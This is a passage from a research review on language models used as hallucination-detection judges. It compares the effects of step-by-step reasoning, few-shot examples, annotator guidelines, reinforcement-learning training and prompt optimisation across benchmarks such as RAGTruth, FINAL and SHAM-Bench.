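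Reasoning seems to have greatly reduced accuracy on the topics with the lowest recall, from 52.5% to 22.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so ignorance alone wouldn't push accuracy this low. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged about 88% of the true sentences and only 32% of the false ones. Kadotani and colleagues don't explain this reversal, which could come from a mistake in the labels or the scoring.

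In a smaller failure, the judge flagged a correct sentence saying that Dodge made the Nitro from the 2007 to the 2012 model year, because it recalled that production ran from 2006 to 2011. It had probably confused model years with calendar years. A judge that answered without reasoning step by step might never have brought up those production dates.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models as judges, with their thinking mode on and off. The judges had to find errors that language models had planted in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, again without a source. On average, thinking helped them locate and correct the errors. In one case, a judge caught the false claim that a Samsung television ran webOS by recalling that LG televisions use webOS and Samsung's use Tizen.

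Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, and let them answer "uncertain". With thinking on, the models flagged more of these texts and said "uncertain" less often. That may not be an improvement, because every text in this test is fabricated and a model that flagged anything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. In the main results, Qwen3-8B caught 95.9% of the English fabrications, but its accuracy on the English passages and answers, half of which were clean, was 53.8%.

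Giving the models web search results generally helped more than thinking did. This fits the explanation that missing knowledge was holding them back.

### What training adds

A prompt can ask a model to reason, but training can also reward it for reasoning that leads to the right spans. The first method to do this for hallucinated spans was RL4HS, from *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers for the same text, each with its reasoning, and a program gives each answer a reward. In the version of this training that Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, build on, the program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

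advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, because the reward depends only on the spans.

The obvious reward is span F1, with a full reward of 1 when both the model and the annotator marked nothing. The model then gets the full reward for marking nothing in a clean text, but in a text with errors it can find the error and still lose over half of the reward by marking too much, such as "a €500,000 roof replacement" instead of "€500,000". Su and colleagues added a correction for this imbalance to RL4HS. Dong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the correction, and found that it raised recall from 55.1 to 58.7 and lowered precision from 66.4 to 62.2. F1 barely changed,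 from 60.2 to 60.4, so the correction seems mainly to have lowered the model's threshold for marking errors.

Dong and colleagues' own method, SOPO, gives the model hints during training. When an answer scores below 0.6, a larger model may identify the faulty reasoning step and provide a guiding question, without revealing the answer. The smaller model then tries again. Its reward shrinks with each extra attempt so it doesn't learn to rely on hints, and it gets no hints in the final test. The table gives span scores on RAGTruth.

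| Judge | Writes reasoning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | Yes | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | Yes | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B reasoning model, prompted | Yes | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| 4B model trained on worked answers | Yes | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| RL4HS, 14B | Yes | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| SOPO, 4B | Yes | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | No | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |

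(Dong and colleagues adjusted the RL4HS scores to make them comparable with the others.)

SOPO beats GPT-5 by 20 points with a far smaller model, but better reasoning probably accounts for only part of the gap. GPT-5 found more of the text that annotators had marked than any trained detector in the table. Its precision was lower because it also marked a lot of text they hadn't. The trained detectors had learned from thousands of RAGTruth examples what those annotators mark and where the marks start and stop. Ordinary training on worked answers brought the 4B model to 58.7, and reinforcement learning with hints then added less than five points. LettuceDetect, which labels each token without writing any reasoning, reached 58.9.

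This advantage can disappear on other data. In SHAM-Bench, LettuceDetect scored 0.833 on RAGTruth's answers to questions but 0.198 on biographies from another collection, while GPT-5-mini with reasoning scored 0.603 on the answers and 0.525 on the biographies. Outside RAGTruth, SOPO still did better than the same model trained without hints, but by smaller margins. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 fact-checking datasets, SOPO had a balanced accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for the model trained without hints.

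The way a model learns to reason also matters. Dong and colleagues gave the larger model 10,000 training examples with their correct answers, had it write out reasoning for each, and trained a copy of the 4B model to imitate its output. That copy reached a span F1 of only 50.1. Reasoning written with the answer already known may teach a model little about how to find one.

### Judges that write no reasoning

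A trained detector may not need to write out its reasoning. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to give either a verdict alone or reasoning followed by a verdict. Each training item had one target response of each kind, both written by a much larger Llama model. On their 1,590 corrected items, ClearCheck had a macro F1 of 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning.

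Reasoning made little difference even on the items that seem to need it most. On claims that require combining facts from several documents, ClearCheck scored 84.3 with reasoning and 83.9 without. On tables and other complicated formats, it did slightly better without reasoning, scoring 69.0 compared with 67.9. A version built on another base model, InternLM2.5-7B, scored 0.9 points higher overall without reasoning.

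The reasoning did seem to help during training. A version trained only on direct answers scored 80.9, about three points lower than ClearCheck's direct answers. ClearCheck may have learned some of the checking procedure from the written reasoning and no longer needed to spell it out. Seo and colleagues still see a use for written reasoning, because a person can read it and spot where the judge went wrong. Models without this training still benefit from writing out their reasoning, as the results for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B show.

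Decision models choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing any text. Liu and colleagues compared five of them with gpt-6-sol, an OpenAI model that generates text, on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error. The closest match was on source-grounded detection, using RAGTruth.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated texts missed | Clean texts flagged | Cost per 1,000 texts | Time per text |
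|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 | 0.3 s |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 | 0.3 s |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 | 2.0 s |

Perplexity Decider matches gpt-6-sol overall at less than a hundredth of the cost, but they make different errors. Perplexity Decider misses nearly a third of the hallucinated texts and hardly ever flags a clean one, while gpt-6-sol catches almost all the hallucinated texts but also flags more than a quarter of the clean ones. Someone checking medical summaries might well pay more for gpt-6-sol because it misses fewer hallucinations.

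The gap was wider on tasks that seem to call for more reasoning. The best decision model trailed gpt-6-sol by about 4 points at finding contradictions within a text, and by about 8 at checking whether a response followed its instructions. This result suggests that reasoning may help, but it doesn't test written reasoning, because Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict and probabilities with no explanation.

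Combining cheap judges can also improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues used the best decision model for texts where its confidence was high and passed the rest to a second model and, if necessary, a third. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of error, where the combination matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1–3% of its cost. They chose how many texts to pass on using the same items they tested on, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

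### When the writer reasons

All of these results concern reasoning by the judge. Reasoning by the model that wrote the text can make its mistakes harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues* (2025) reports that asking the writing model to think step by step makes it hallucinate less often, but also weakens the signals that many detectors use, such as the probability it assigned to each token. A judge that reads only the finished text doesn't use those probabilities, so it may not be affected in the same way.

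## Which helps more when examples and reasoning are tested side by side?

In the most careful side-by-side test, step-by-step reasoning helped more than annotated examples. When four large models listed the errors in news summaries, their average F1 was 0.46 with a zero-shot prompt, 0.54 with three examples and 0.60 with a step-by-step prompt. Results for small models are less consistent, and on some tasks neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning helps reliably.

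### A benchmark of listed errors

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL for this test. They started from 1,650 summaries in an older dataset, DeFacto, whose annotators had explained in a sentence or two what was wrong with each faulty summary. Of these summaries, 1,150 were labelled in DeFacto as containing errors and 500 as clean.

The researchers annotated the summaries themselves, in two stages. They first rewrote each explanation as a list with one error per entry. For example, they split one explanation, that the article didn't give two footballers' first names or say which club had signed them, into three errors. Only about a quarter of the explanations needed no changes. They also dropped summaries that were almost entirely made up.

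In the second stage, GPT-4o searched for errors that the DeFacto annotators had missed. Its prompt asked for as many candidates as possible, and the researchers threw out the wrong ones. The search raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and found errors in 128 of the 500 supposedly clean summaries. The researchers removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a candidate was an error. One of these said that an astronaut had left the space station, while the article said only that the time had come for his departure. Two people checked GPT-4o's candidates for 150 summaries and agreed on 88% of them.

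This left 1,405 summaries, 1,121 with errors and 284 without. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used 140 of the summaries to develop their prompts and the other 1,265 for the test.

GPT-4o also matched the errors that each judge reported to the errors on the list. In one example, a summary says that police in Peru clashed with squatters at a gold mine in the north of the country. The article doesn't mention Peru, gold or the north, so there are three true errors. The judge reports "north", "gold" and the omission of the casualties. GPT-4o matches the first two to true errors and the third to nothing, so precision and recall are both 2/3. A report counts as a match if it picks out the right fact, even if the reason given is wrong. If a judge reports the same error twice, the repeat lowers its precision.

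### Examples made the judges more alike, and reasoning made them better

All four judges date from 2024. For each kind of prompt, the researchers wrote two versions and gave each judge the one that had worked better for that judge on the 140 development summaries. The last column of the table, calculated from recall and precision, shows how many errors the judge reported for every 100 actual errors.

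| Judge | Prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | Reports per 100 true errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 50 |
| | Three examples | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 95 |
| | Step-by-step | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zero-shot | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 33 |
| | Three examples | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 59 |
| | Step-by-step | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 102 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Zero-shot | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 107 |
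| | Three examples | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 59 |
| | Step-by-step | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Zero-shot | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 106 |
| | Three examples | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 84 |
| | Step-by-step | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92 |
| Average | Zero-shot | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 74 |
| | Three examples | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 74 |
| | Step-by-step | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 89 |

The step-by-step prompt had the highest F1 for every judge, although its lead over the examples was only 0.02 for GPT-4o.

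The examples had opposite effects on different judges. Without them, GPT-4o and Claude reported far fewer errors than there were. Adding examples made both report more, so recall rose and precision fell. Gemini and Llama had been reporting slightly too many errors, and the examples made them report fewer, so recall fell and precision rose.

This looks mostly like a change in decision threshold. F1 favours a balance between precision and recall, so a judge that reports too few errors can raise its F1 just by reporting more. GPT-4o and Claude had been reporting too few, and they made nearly all the gains. Gemini and Llama, which were already balanced, gained only 0.01 each. The examples may mainly have shown the judges how many errors are typical.

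The gains from reasoning are harder to explain this way. For Gemini and Llama, the step-by-step prompt raised both recall and precision above their zero-shot levels, which a change in threshold alone would not normally do. On average, it also found more errors than the few-shot prompt, with the same precision.

The examples didn't help as much as they might have with true but unsupported phrases. One of the three, about a fatal house fire in Forest Gate, marks "east London" as an error in the summary. Forest Gate is in east London, but the article doesn't say so. This is the same kind of error as "Vermeer's birthplace", so the example shows clearly that such phrases count as errors. Even so, Gemini and Llama found fewer errors overall with this example in the prompt than without it.

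GPT-4o's scores call for some caution because the model helped find the errors it was later tested on. Its search added roughly a quarter of them, and the search prompt contained two of the three examples in the few-shot prompt. This could have inflated GPT-4o's recall with examples in particular, and it was the only judge that found more errors with examples than with reasoning.

The prompts also differed in ways other than examples and reasoning. The step-by-step prompts lacked the explicit instruction to ignore omissions, which probably lowered their precision somewhat. One of the two also told the judge to split the summary into statements, then check whether the article contradicts or fails to support each one. If a judge did best with that version, some of its gain may come from this procedure. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tried dividing the task into two steps and hinting that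 errors were present, but neither beat the plain step-by-step prompt unless the judge had access to the true labels. They never combined examples with reasoning.

### Small models and the word "not"

Small models gain less consistently. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on sentences with and without "not". Adding "not" to a true claim about the football club Bayern Munich turns it into a hallucination, and adding it to a false claim can make the claim true. A model that processes the negation correctly should change its answer.

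The test has 1,950 pairs of texts, each an original and its negated version. GPT-4o wrote and checked the negated versions, and the researchers then reviewed them all. The pairs draw on three older collections: HaluEval (answers, dialogue and summaries), BamBoo (statements about scientific papers) and a set of sentences from biographies. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict each time. The table shows averages over the four models, calculated from the published scores, with the original text first and the negated text second.

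| Prompt | HaluEval, accuracy (%) | BamBoo, F1 | Biographies, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 39 / 34 | 79 / 39 | 62 / 46 |
| Two examples | 62 / 48 | 76 / 38 | 63 / 48 |
| Four examples | 58 / 48 | 77 / 42 | 59 / 49 |
| Two examples and reasoning | 60 / 51 | 70 / 37 | 57 / 50 |
| Four examples and reasoning | 64 / 51 | 69 / 38 | 54 / 50 |

Seo, Moon and Lim conclude that, among the prompts without reasoning, those with two examples did best on average. But the large gain on HaluEval comes largely from one model, Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy on the original texts rose from 2% to 74%. The researchers attribute the 2% to the model's failure to follow the instructions. For the other three models, two examples raised average accuracy on those texts from 51% to 58%. On BamBoo, two examples didn't help.

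Adding reasoning to the examples gave no consistent gain. On the original HaluEval texts, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 63% to 54% when the prompt had two examples, but raised it from 52% to 70% when the prompt had four. On the original BamBoo statements, adding reasoning to two examples lowered Llama-2-7B's F1 from 69 to 48. No test used reasoning without examples.

Reasoning probably didn't help on the negated biographies, despite a small apparent gain. With two examples and reasoning, three of the four models scored exactly 50%. Half of these sentences are hallucinated, so a model that gave the same verdict every time would get that score. The models tended to call negated text hallucinated whether or not it was, so these three may have given that verdict every time without distinguishing between the sentences.

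### Is Mike right about the tulips?

In *OnionEval* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), reasoning improved the results of two small Llama models far more than examples did, though the task was unusual. The judge has no source to check against, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. In the simplest version, it says whether a single statement, such as "Tulip flowers are generally black", is wrong. In a harder version, the statement is part of a short story. Mike is reading a book that says tulips are generally black, but he disagrees and thinks they are generally purple. The judge has to say whether Mike is right.

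Llama 3.2 3B was 90.7% accurate on single statements, and Llama 3.1 8B was 98.5% accurate. Both scored below 1% on the stories. Sun and colleagues then tried examples and reasoning separately.

| Prompt for the stories | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| One example | 2.6% | 15.3% |
| Two examples | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Three examples | 13.7% | 49.9% |
| Four examples | 10.0% | 61.1% |
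| Five examples | 19.5% | 66.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.9% | 69.5% |

Five examples were nearly as good as reasoning for the 8B model but much worse for the 3B model. Sun and colleagues write that a single example made the 3B model do worse than it did with the plain prompt, but they report two different scores for the plain prompt: 23.9% in the text and 0.9% in the main results table. One example hurt the model if the higher score is correct, and helped it very slightly if the lower one is.

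Sun and colleagues think these models know the facts but reason poorly about them in context. Weak reasoning alone doesn't explain a score near zero, though, because guessing between "yes" and "no" would give about 50%. In the published template, the book is wrong and Mike is right. If every story follows that template, the correct answer is always "yes", and a judge that always answers "no" scores zero. The models may have been reacting to the false statement in the book instead of answering the question about Mike.

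The plain prompt was also confusing because it asked the model to think step by step but reply only with "yes" or "no". The main test limited replies to 32 tokens, and any reply that didn't answer the question counted as wrong. Examples and reasoning may have helped partly by making the task clear. Supplying relevant facts from Google's Knowledge Graph left both models below 8%. This fits that explanation, because the models had already learned most of the facts.

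### Earlier tests

Results have been mixed since the first tests of this kind. In *HaluEval* (2023), which introduced the collection of the same name, step-by-step reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy at detecting hallucinations from 62.6% to 59.6% on answers to questions and from 72.4% to 71.4% on dialogue, but raised it from 58.5% to 61.2% on summaries. The researchers suggest that a judge can use logic to find contradictions between a summary and its source, whereas in the other tasks the extra text may interfere with the verdict. They also showed ChatGPT correct versions to contrast with the hallucinated ones, which is different from giving it labelled examples, and its accuracy fell to about 49% on both answers and summaries.

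A year later, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPDAI at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, combined examples and reasoning for a shared task, a competition in which all teams use the same data. They used a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge to detect hallucinations in definitions, translations and paraphrases. Adding two to eight examples raised accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. Adding reasoning to the examples then changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.8 points. The largest gain came with eight examples, and Wei and colleagues conclude that reasoning works better when the prompt has more examples. But each of the competition's two tracks had only about 500 validation items, so 1.8 points is roughly nine answers. Rewriting the instructions raised accuracy more, by up to 3.4 points.

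### Why the results differ

A full comparison needs four prompts: one with examples, one with reasoning, one with both and one with neither. Each of the four studies left out one of these prompts.

| Study | Judges | Verdict | Prompts compared | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | Four large models | List of errors | Neither, examples, reasoning | Reasoning |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B | Yes or no | Neither, examples, reasoning | Reasoning |
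| Seo, Moon and Lim | Four models, 4B to 8B | Yes or no | Neither, examples, both | Varies by task and model |
| Wei and colleagues | One 14B model | Yes or no | Neither, examples, both | Nearly equal |

The form of the verdict probably affects how much reasoning helps. To list every error, a judge has to check the whole summary, and writing out its reasoning helps it avoid skipping parts. For a yes-or-no verdict, it can stop at the first error it finds. Many of the yes-or-no items are also single sentences or short answers, so there is less to check.

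Model size probably matters too, because small models sometimes fail to follow the instructions at all. For Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, two examples fixed this. A large model that already answers in the right format can't improve this way.

But model size can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning didn't consistently help Qwen3-4B in the test with negated text, but it helped the same model greatly in SHAM-Bench, where the judge has to find each error, as in FINAL. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most when the judge has to locate errors. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving the same model the same texts and changing only the form of the verdict.

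Two studies from earlier sections provide the comparisons missing from FINAL. In SHAM-Bench, reasoning helped GPT-5-mini even though the prompts already contained examples. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, nine worked examples and a reworded rule helped o1 even though the prompts already asked for reasoning. So examples and reasoning each seem to help when the other is already present, at least for larger models. A developer who has room for the extra text should try both together before choosing between them.

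### What competitors did in 2026

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task in which 13 teams trained models to judge answers to Arabic questions. The rules required a fine-tuned open model with no more than 13 billion parameters and banned search. The competition therefore gives an idea of how training compares with a plain prompt, but it doesn't show whether examples or reasoning work better.

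One task was to detect hallucinated answers to new questions. The winning team, REGLAT, combined three small Arabic models that only classify text. It scored 0.772 on AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The system had scored 0.941 on the development data, but the final test was harder because all its questions came from a collection designed to make models hallucinate. When the answers also came from models that the detectors hadn't seen in training, the best score was 0.767.

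In another task, systems had to detect a hallucination and then pick the correct answer from six options. The organisers' baseline was Fanar, a 9-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers with only a prompt. The table gives the combined score for both steps, out of 100, when systems were shown the options only after deciding whether there was a hallucination.

| Topic | Prompted baseline | Trained entrants | Entrants below the baseline |
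|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge | 62.8 | 62.2 to 85.9 | 1 of 6 |
| General knowledge | 67.9 | 62.6 to 83.5 | 3 of 4 |

The best trained system beat the prompted model by 16 to 23 points, but on general knowledge, three of the four trained systems did worse than the prompted one. The same team won on both topics. It trained its model on altered examples and reordered options, and the model separately identified the true option and the one that matched the answer. If the two differed, the system called the answer hallucinated.

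### The missing test on current models

No published study seems to have tested all four prompts on hallucination judges from 2026. The closest compares prompting techniques for annotation in general. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested whether a model can replace a human annotator. Their method replaces one of several human labels for each item with the model's label and checks how much agreement drops. A model passes if the data show that disagreement grows by less than a set margin, 10% by default.

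Omar and colleagues tested 18 models and five prompting techniques on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with the default step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with the best technique for each model. The step-by-step prompt was not always the best choice, even for recent models. But some of the increase may be luck, because taking the best of five attempts would raise the number of passes even if the techniques were equally good.

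Two newer papers on hallucination judges do not test examples and reasoning side by side. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) varied how the prompt defines a hallucination, and their models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. *ToolHACE* (2026), which covers answers based on the output of software tools, compares zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and fine-tuning. It uses GPT-4o as the prompted judge and does not test reasoning separately.

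The results from 2024 may not carry over to reasoning models, which need no step-by-step instruction and may respond differently to examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) examines why worked examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models on other tasks. It describes the process in two parts. Given a question x and a set of worked examples D, the model writes reasoning z and then an answer y:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

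The examples appear in both factors, so they can lead the model to reason badly, or to draw the wrong answer from good reasoning.

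## Do fuller instructions, hints or a divided task help?

Fuller instructions can help a lot when the labels follow rules that a model couldn't guess. In one test on biomedical texts, adding the human annotators' guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73. Hints and divided tasks have helped hallucination judges less. They often change how much a judge flags without making it much better at telling good text from bad.

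### Giving the model the annotators' rules

People who label data usually work from written guidelines that settle the borderline cases. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested whether the same guidelines help a language model. Their study is about annotation in general and doesn't cover hallucinations. The models had to find and label names in biomedical texts, such as those of diseases, chemicals and genes. An answer counted only if its label, start and end all matched the human annotation.

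The minimal prompt contained a short instruction, the labels and the output format. A second prompt added the original human guidelines, and a third used a refined version of them. The table gives F1 for the three prompts, in that order, on 100 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.31 → 0.55 → 0.56 |
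| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.58 → 0.64 → 0.65 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.53 → 0.54 |

The original guidelines raised all nine scores, by 0.12 on average. (The paper also gives DeepSeek's minimal-prompt score on BC5CDR as 0.65, in another table. If that is the right figure, the guidelines didn't help there.)

The gains were largest on NCBI Disease, probably because its rules are the hardest to guess. In the sentence "Diastrophic dysplasia is an autosomal recessive disease", annotators label the first two words as a Specific Disease and the last three as a Disease Class. A disease name that describes another noun gets a third label, Modifier. A model could understand the sentence and still label it wrongly. BC5CDR has labels only for chemicals and diseases, and GPT-5 already scored 0.80 on it with the minimal prompt.

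A hallucination judge has a similar problem, since it can't infer whether a particular set of annotators counted "Vermeer's birthplace" as an error. Guidelines might therefore help it too. But these guidelines contain examples as well as rules, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

To refine the guidelines, Kim and colleagues had the model label ten other texts, compared its labels with the human ones, and picked out the most common kind of mistake. A language model then explained the mistake, turned the explanation into a general rule with exceptions, and added the rule to the guidelines. They repeated this until the score stopped rising. GPT-5, for example, had missed conditions that appear in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". A new rule about lists cut missed Disease Class names in the ten texts from seven to one. The rule also led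 the model to label "copper accumulation", which the annotators had left unmarked.

The refined guidelines added only 0.01 to 0.03 in eight of the nine cases, and 0.05 for GPT-5 on BioRED. Four of the nine gains were statistically significant at the 5% level. Still, the most expensive run cost only about $4.

Models that reasoned more made somewhat better use of the guidelines. Kim and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings for GPT-5 and Gemini, and two models for DeepSeek. More reasoning raised F1 on average by 0.09 with the original guidelines and by 0.06 with the minimal prompt. The difference between these gains is small, but it fits their view that applying a detailed rule to a new case takes reasoning.

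Guidelines did not consistently help small models in a pilot test. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 0.10 to 0.07 with the original guidelines and to 0.05 with the refined ones. Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.26 with the original guidelines but was only 0.22 with the refined ones. These scores are so low that the models may not have been able to do the task at all.

### Four rules for a hallucination judge

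The labelling prompt in Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, shows what written rules can look like for hallucinations. GPT-4o labelled answers to questions in English and Arabic, many of which invite a common misconception. It saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be judged, and wrote one sentence of reasoning before its label. The prompt had four rules:

- Compare the facts and not the wording, so that a valid paraphrase counts as correct.
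- Label an answer as hallucinated if it is partly right but contains a clear factual error.
- Never label an answer such as "I don't know" or "it depends" as hallucinated.
- Trust the reference answer even if it contradicts popular belief.

Each rule settles a case that reasonable people could disagree about. For example, someone who wanted useful answers might count "it depends" as a failure. The last rule guards against knowledge interference, since a judge might otherwise accept a misconception it learned in training.

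GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator, who couldn't see its labels, on 91.1% of 180 answers. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. This is a good result, but Alansari and colleagues don't report a run without the four rules, so we can't tell how much the rules helped. They may have mattered for only a small share of the answers, since the human annotator worked from a single, shorter rule and still mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

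A judge may also not follow a written rule. In FINAL, the benchmark of listed errors in news summaries, some judges flagged omissions even though their instructions excluded them.

### Clearer rules can make judges agree and still be wrong

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics (lists of grading criteria) made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people. The method used no human labels.

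This could happen with the pool summary. Two judges might disagree about "should reopen in April", which is a valid inference. A new rule to flag any date that the source doesn't state would make them agree, but they would both be wrong.

Kim and colleagues did get slightly closer to the human labels by refining their guidelines, probably because every new rule came from a comparison with human labels, even if only for ten texts. But human labels may not always be necessary. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites a method called CalibratedRubric, which uses only the judges' agreement with each other and drops the criteria where it is low. This brought the judges closer to human labels. Dropping a vague criterion may be safer than rewriting it, since a rewrite can give it the wrong meaning. ResearchRubrics, a study also cited there, found that concrete examples improved the criteria and that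 having a language model expand the criteria made them worse.

### Letting a program write the prompt

Developers can also use a program to optimise the prompt. Huang and Lane used MIPROv2, which searches for the instructions and examples that score highest on a tuning set. Their tuning set had 45 examples, five from each of SHAM-Bench's nine test sets. The table gives span F1 for judges that reason, with the hand-written prompt first and the optimised prompt second.

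| Task | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to open questions | 0.402 → 0.364 | 0.369 → 0.329 | 0.355 → 0.348 |
| Answers based on a supplied passage | 0.603 → 0.636 | 0.647 → 0.748 | 0.539 → 0.790 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.528 → 0.536 | 0.511 → 0.490 | 0.495 → 0.360 |
| Biographies | 0.525 → 0.476 | 0.328 → 0.328 | 0.384 → 0.317 |
| Summaries | 0.495 → 0.532 | 0.457 → 0.462 | 0.442 → 0.451 |
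| Translations | 0.435 → 0.437 | 0.338 → 0.316 | 0.338 → 0.343 |
| Average | 0.498 → 0.497 | 0.442 → 0.446 | 0.425 → 0.435 |

The averages hardly changed, because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others. All three models improved on summaries and on answers based on a passage, but got worse on open questions. The loss on open questions came entirely from one of the two datasets, Mu-SHROOM, where GPT-5-mini fell from 0.642 to 0.520. All three improved slightly on the other dataset, FAVABench.

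Huang and Lane think the optimiser adapted too closely to its few examples. This is plausible because the score on each dataset comes from only five texts, so a prompt can easily score best by luck.

The optimised prompt seems to have made OLMo-3 mark almost nothing in the three test sets from RAGTruth, so its rise from 0.539 to 0.790, the largest gain in the table, probably doesn't come from better detection. With this prompt, OLMo-3 averaged 0.63 on the three sets, close to the 0.65 that a judge would get by never marking anything. Its average precision and recall were also equal on each set, as they would be for such a judge. Marking almost nothing would also explain its large loss on structured data, where more of the texts contain errors.

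### Asking whether there are errors before asking for a list

Peisakhovsky and colleagues used FINAL to test whether a judge does better when the task is split into two steps. The first step decides whether a summary has any errors, and the judge then lists them only if the answer is yes. They tried three versions of the first step. In one, the judge answered the yes-or-no question itself. In another, TrueTeacher, an 11-billion-parameter model trained for that question, answered it. The third used the true labels to simulate a perfect first step.

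In the second step, they also tried adding a hint that the summary contains errors. The table gives averages over the four judges, with some of the precision figures calculated from the individual scores.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, undivided | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Judge's own yes-or-no step first | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| The same, with a hint | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
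| TrueTeacher first | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a hint | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Perfect first step | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a hint | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Asking the judge to decide first, yes or no, whether a summary contained errors lowered F1 by 0.05 or 0.06 for every judge. When the judge wrongly passed a summary at this step, it never listed the errors in that summary. Recall fell from 0.57 to 0.42, so the first step lost about a quarter of the errors that the judge would otherwise have found.

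Even a perfect first step would add only 0.03 to the average F1. It can't raise recall, because it doesn't help the judge find errors in a summary that has them. It can only prevent false alarms on clean summaries. Judging from the scores, these are only about a third of all false alarms, and the rest are in summaries that also contain real errors.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues then compared the judges' direct yes-or-no answers about whether a summary was faulty with labels derived from the judges' lists of errors. A summary counted as faulty if the judge listed at least one error. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The labels from the lists had a higher F1. The direct answers had higher precision but lower recall, so the judges were more cautious when they only had to answer yes or no. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to list every error makes a judge read more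 thoroughly.

A lower decision threshold could also explain this result. About 80% of the summaries in FINAL contain errors, so a judge that called every summary faulty would get an F1 of about 0.89. Almost anything that makes a judge flag more summaries will therefore raise its F1 here. Balanced accuracy would show whether the lists help a judge tell faulty summaries from clean ones.

### Telling the judge that there are errors

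The fairest test of the hint uses the perfect first step, because the hint is then always true and the judge gets the same summaries with and without it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues expected the hint to raise recall, but recall rose only from 0.57 to 0.58, and precision fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

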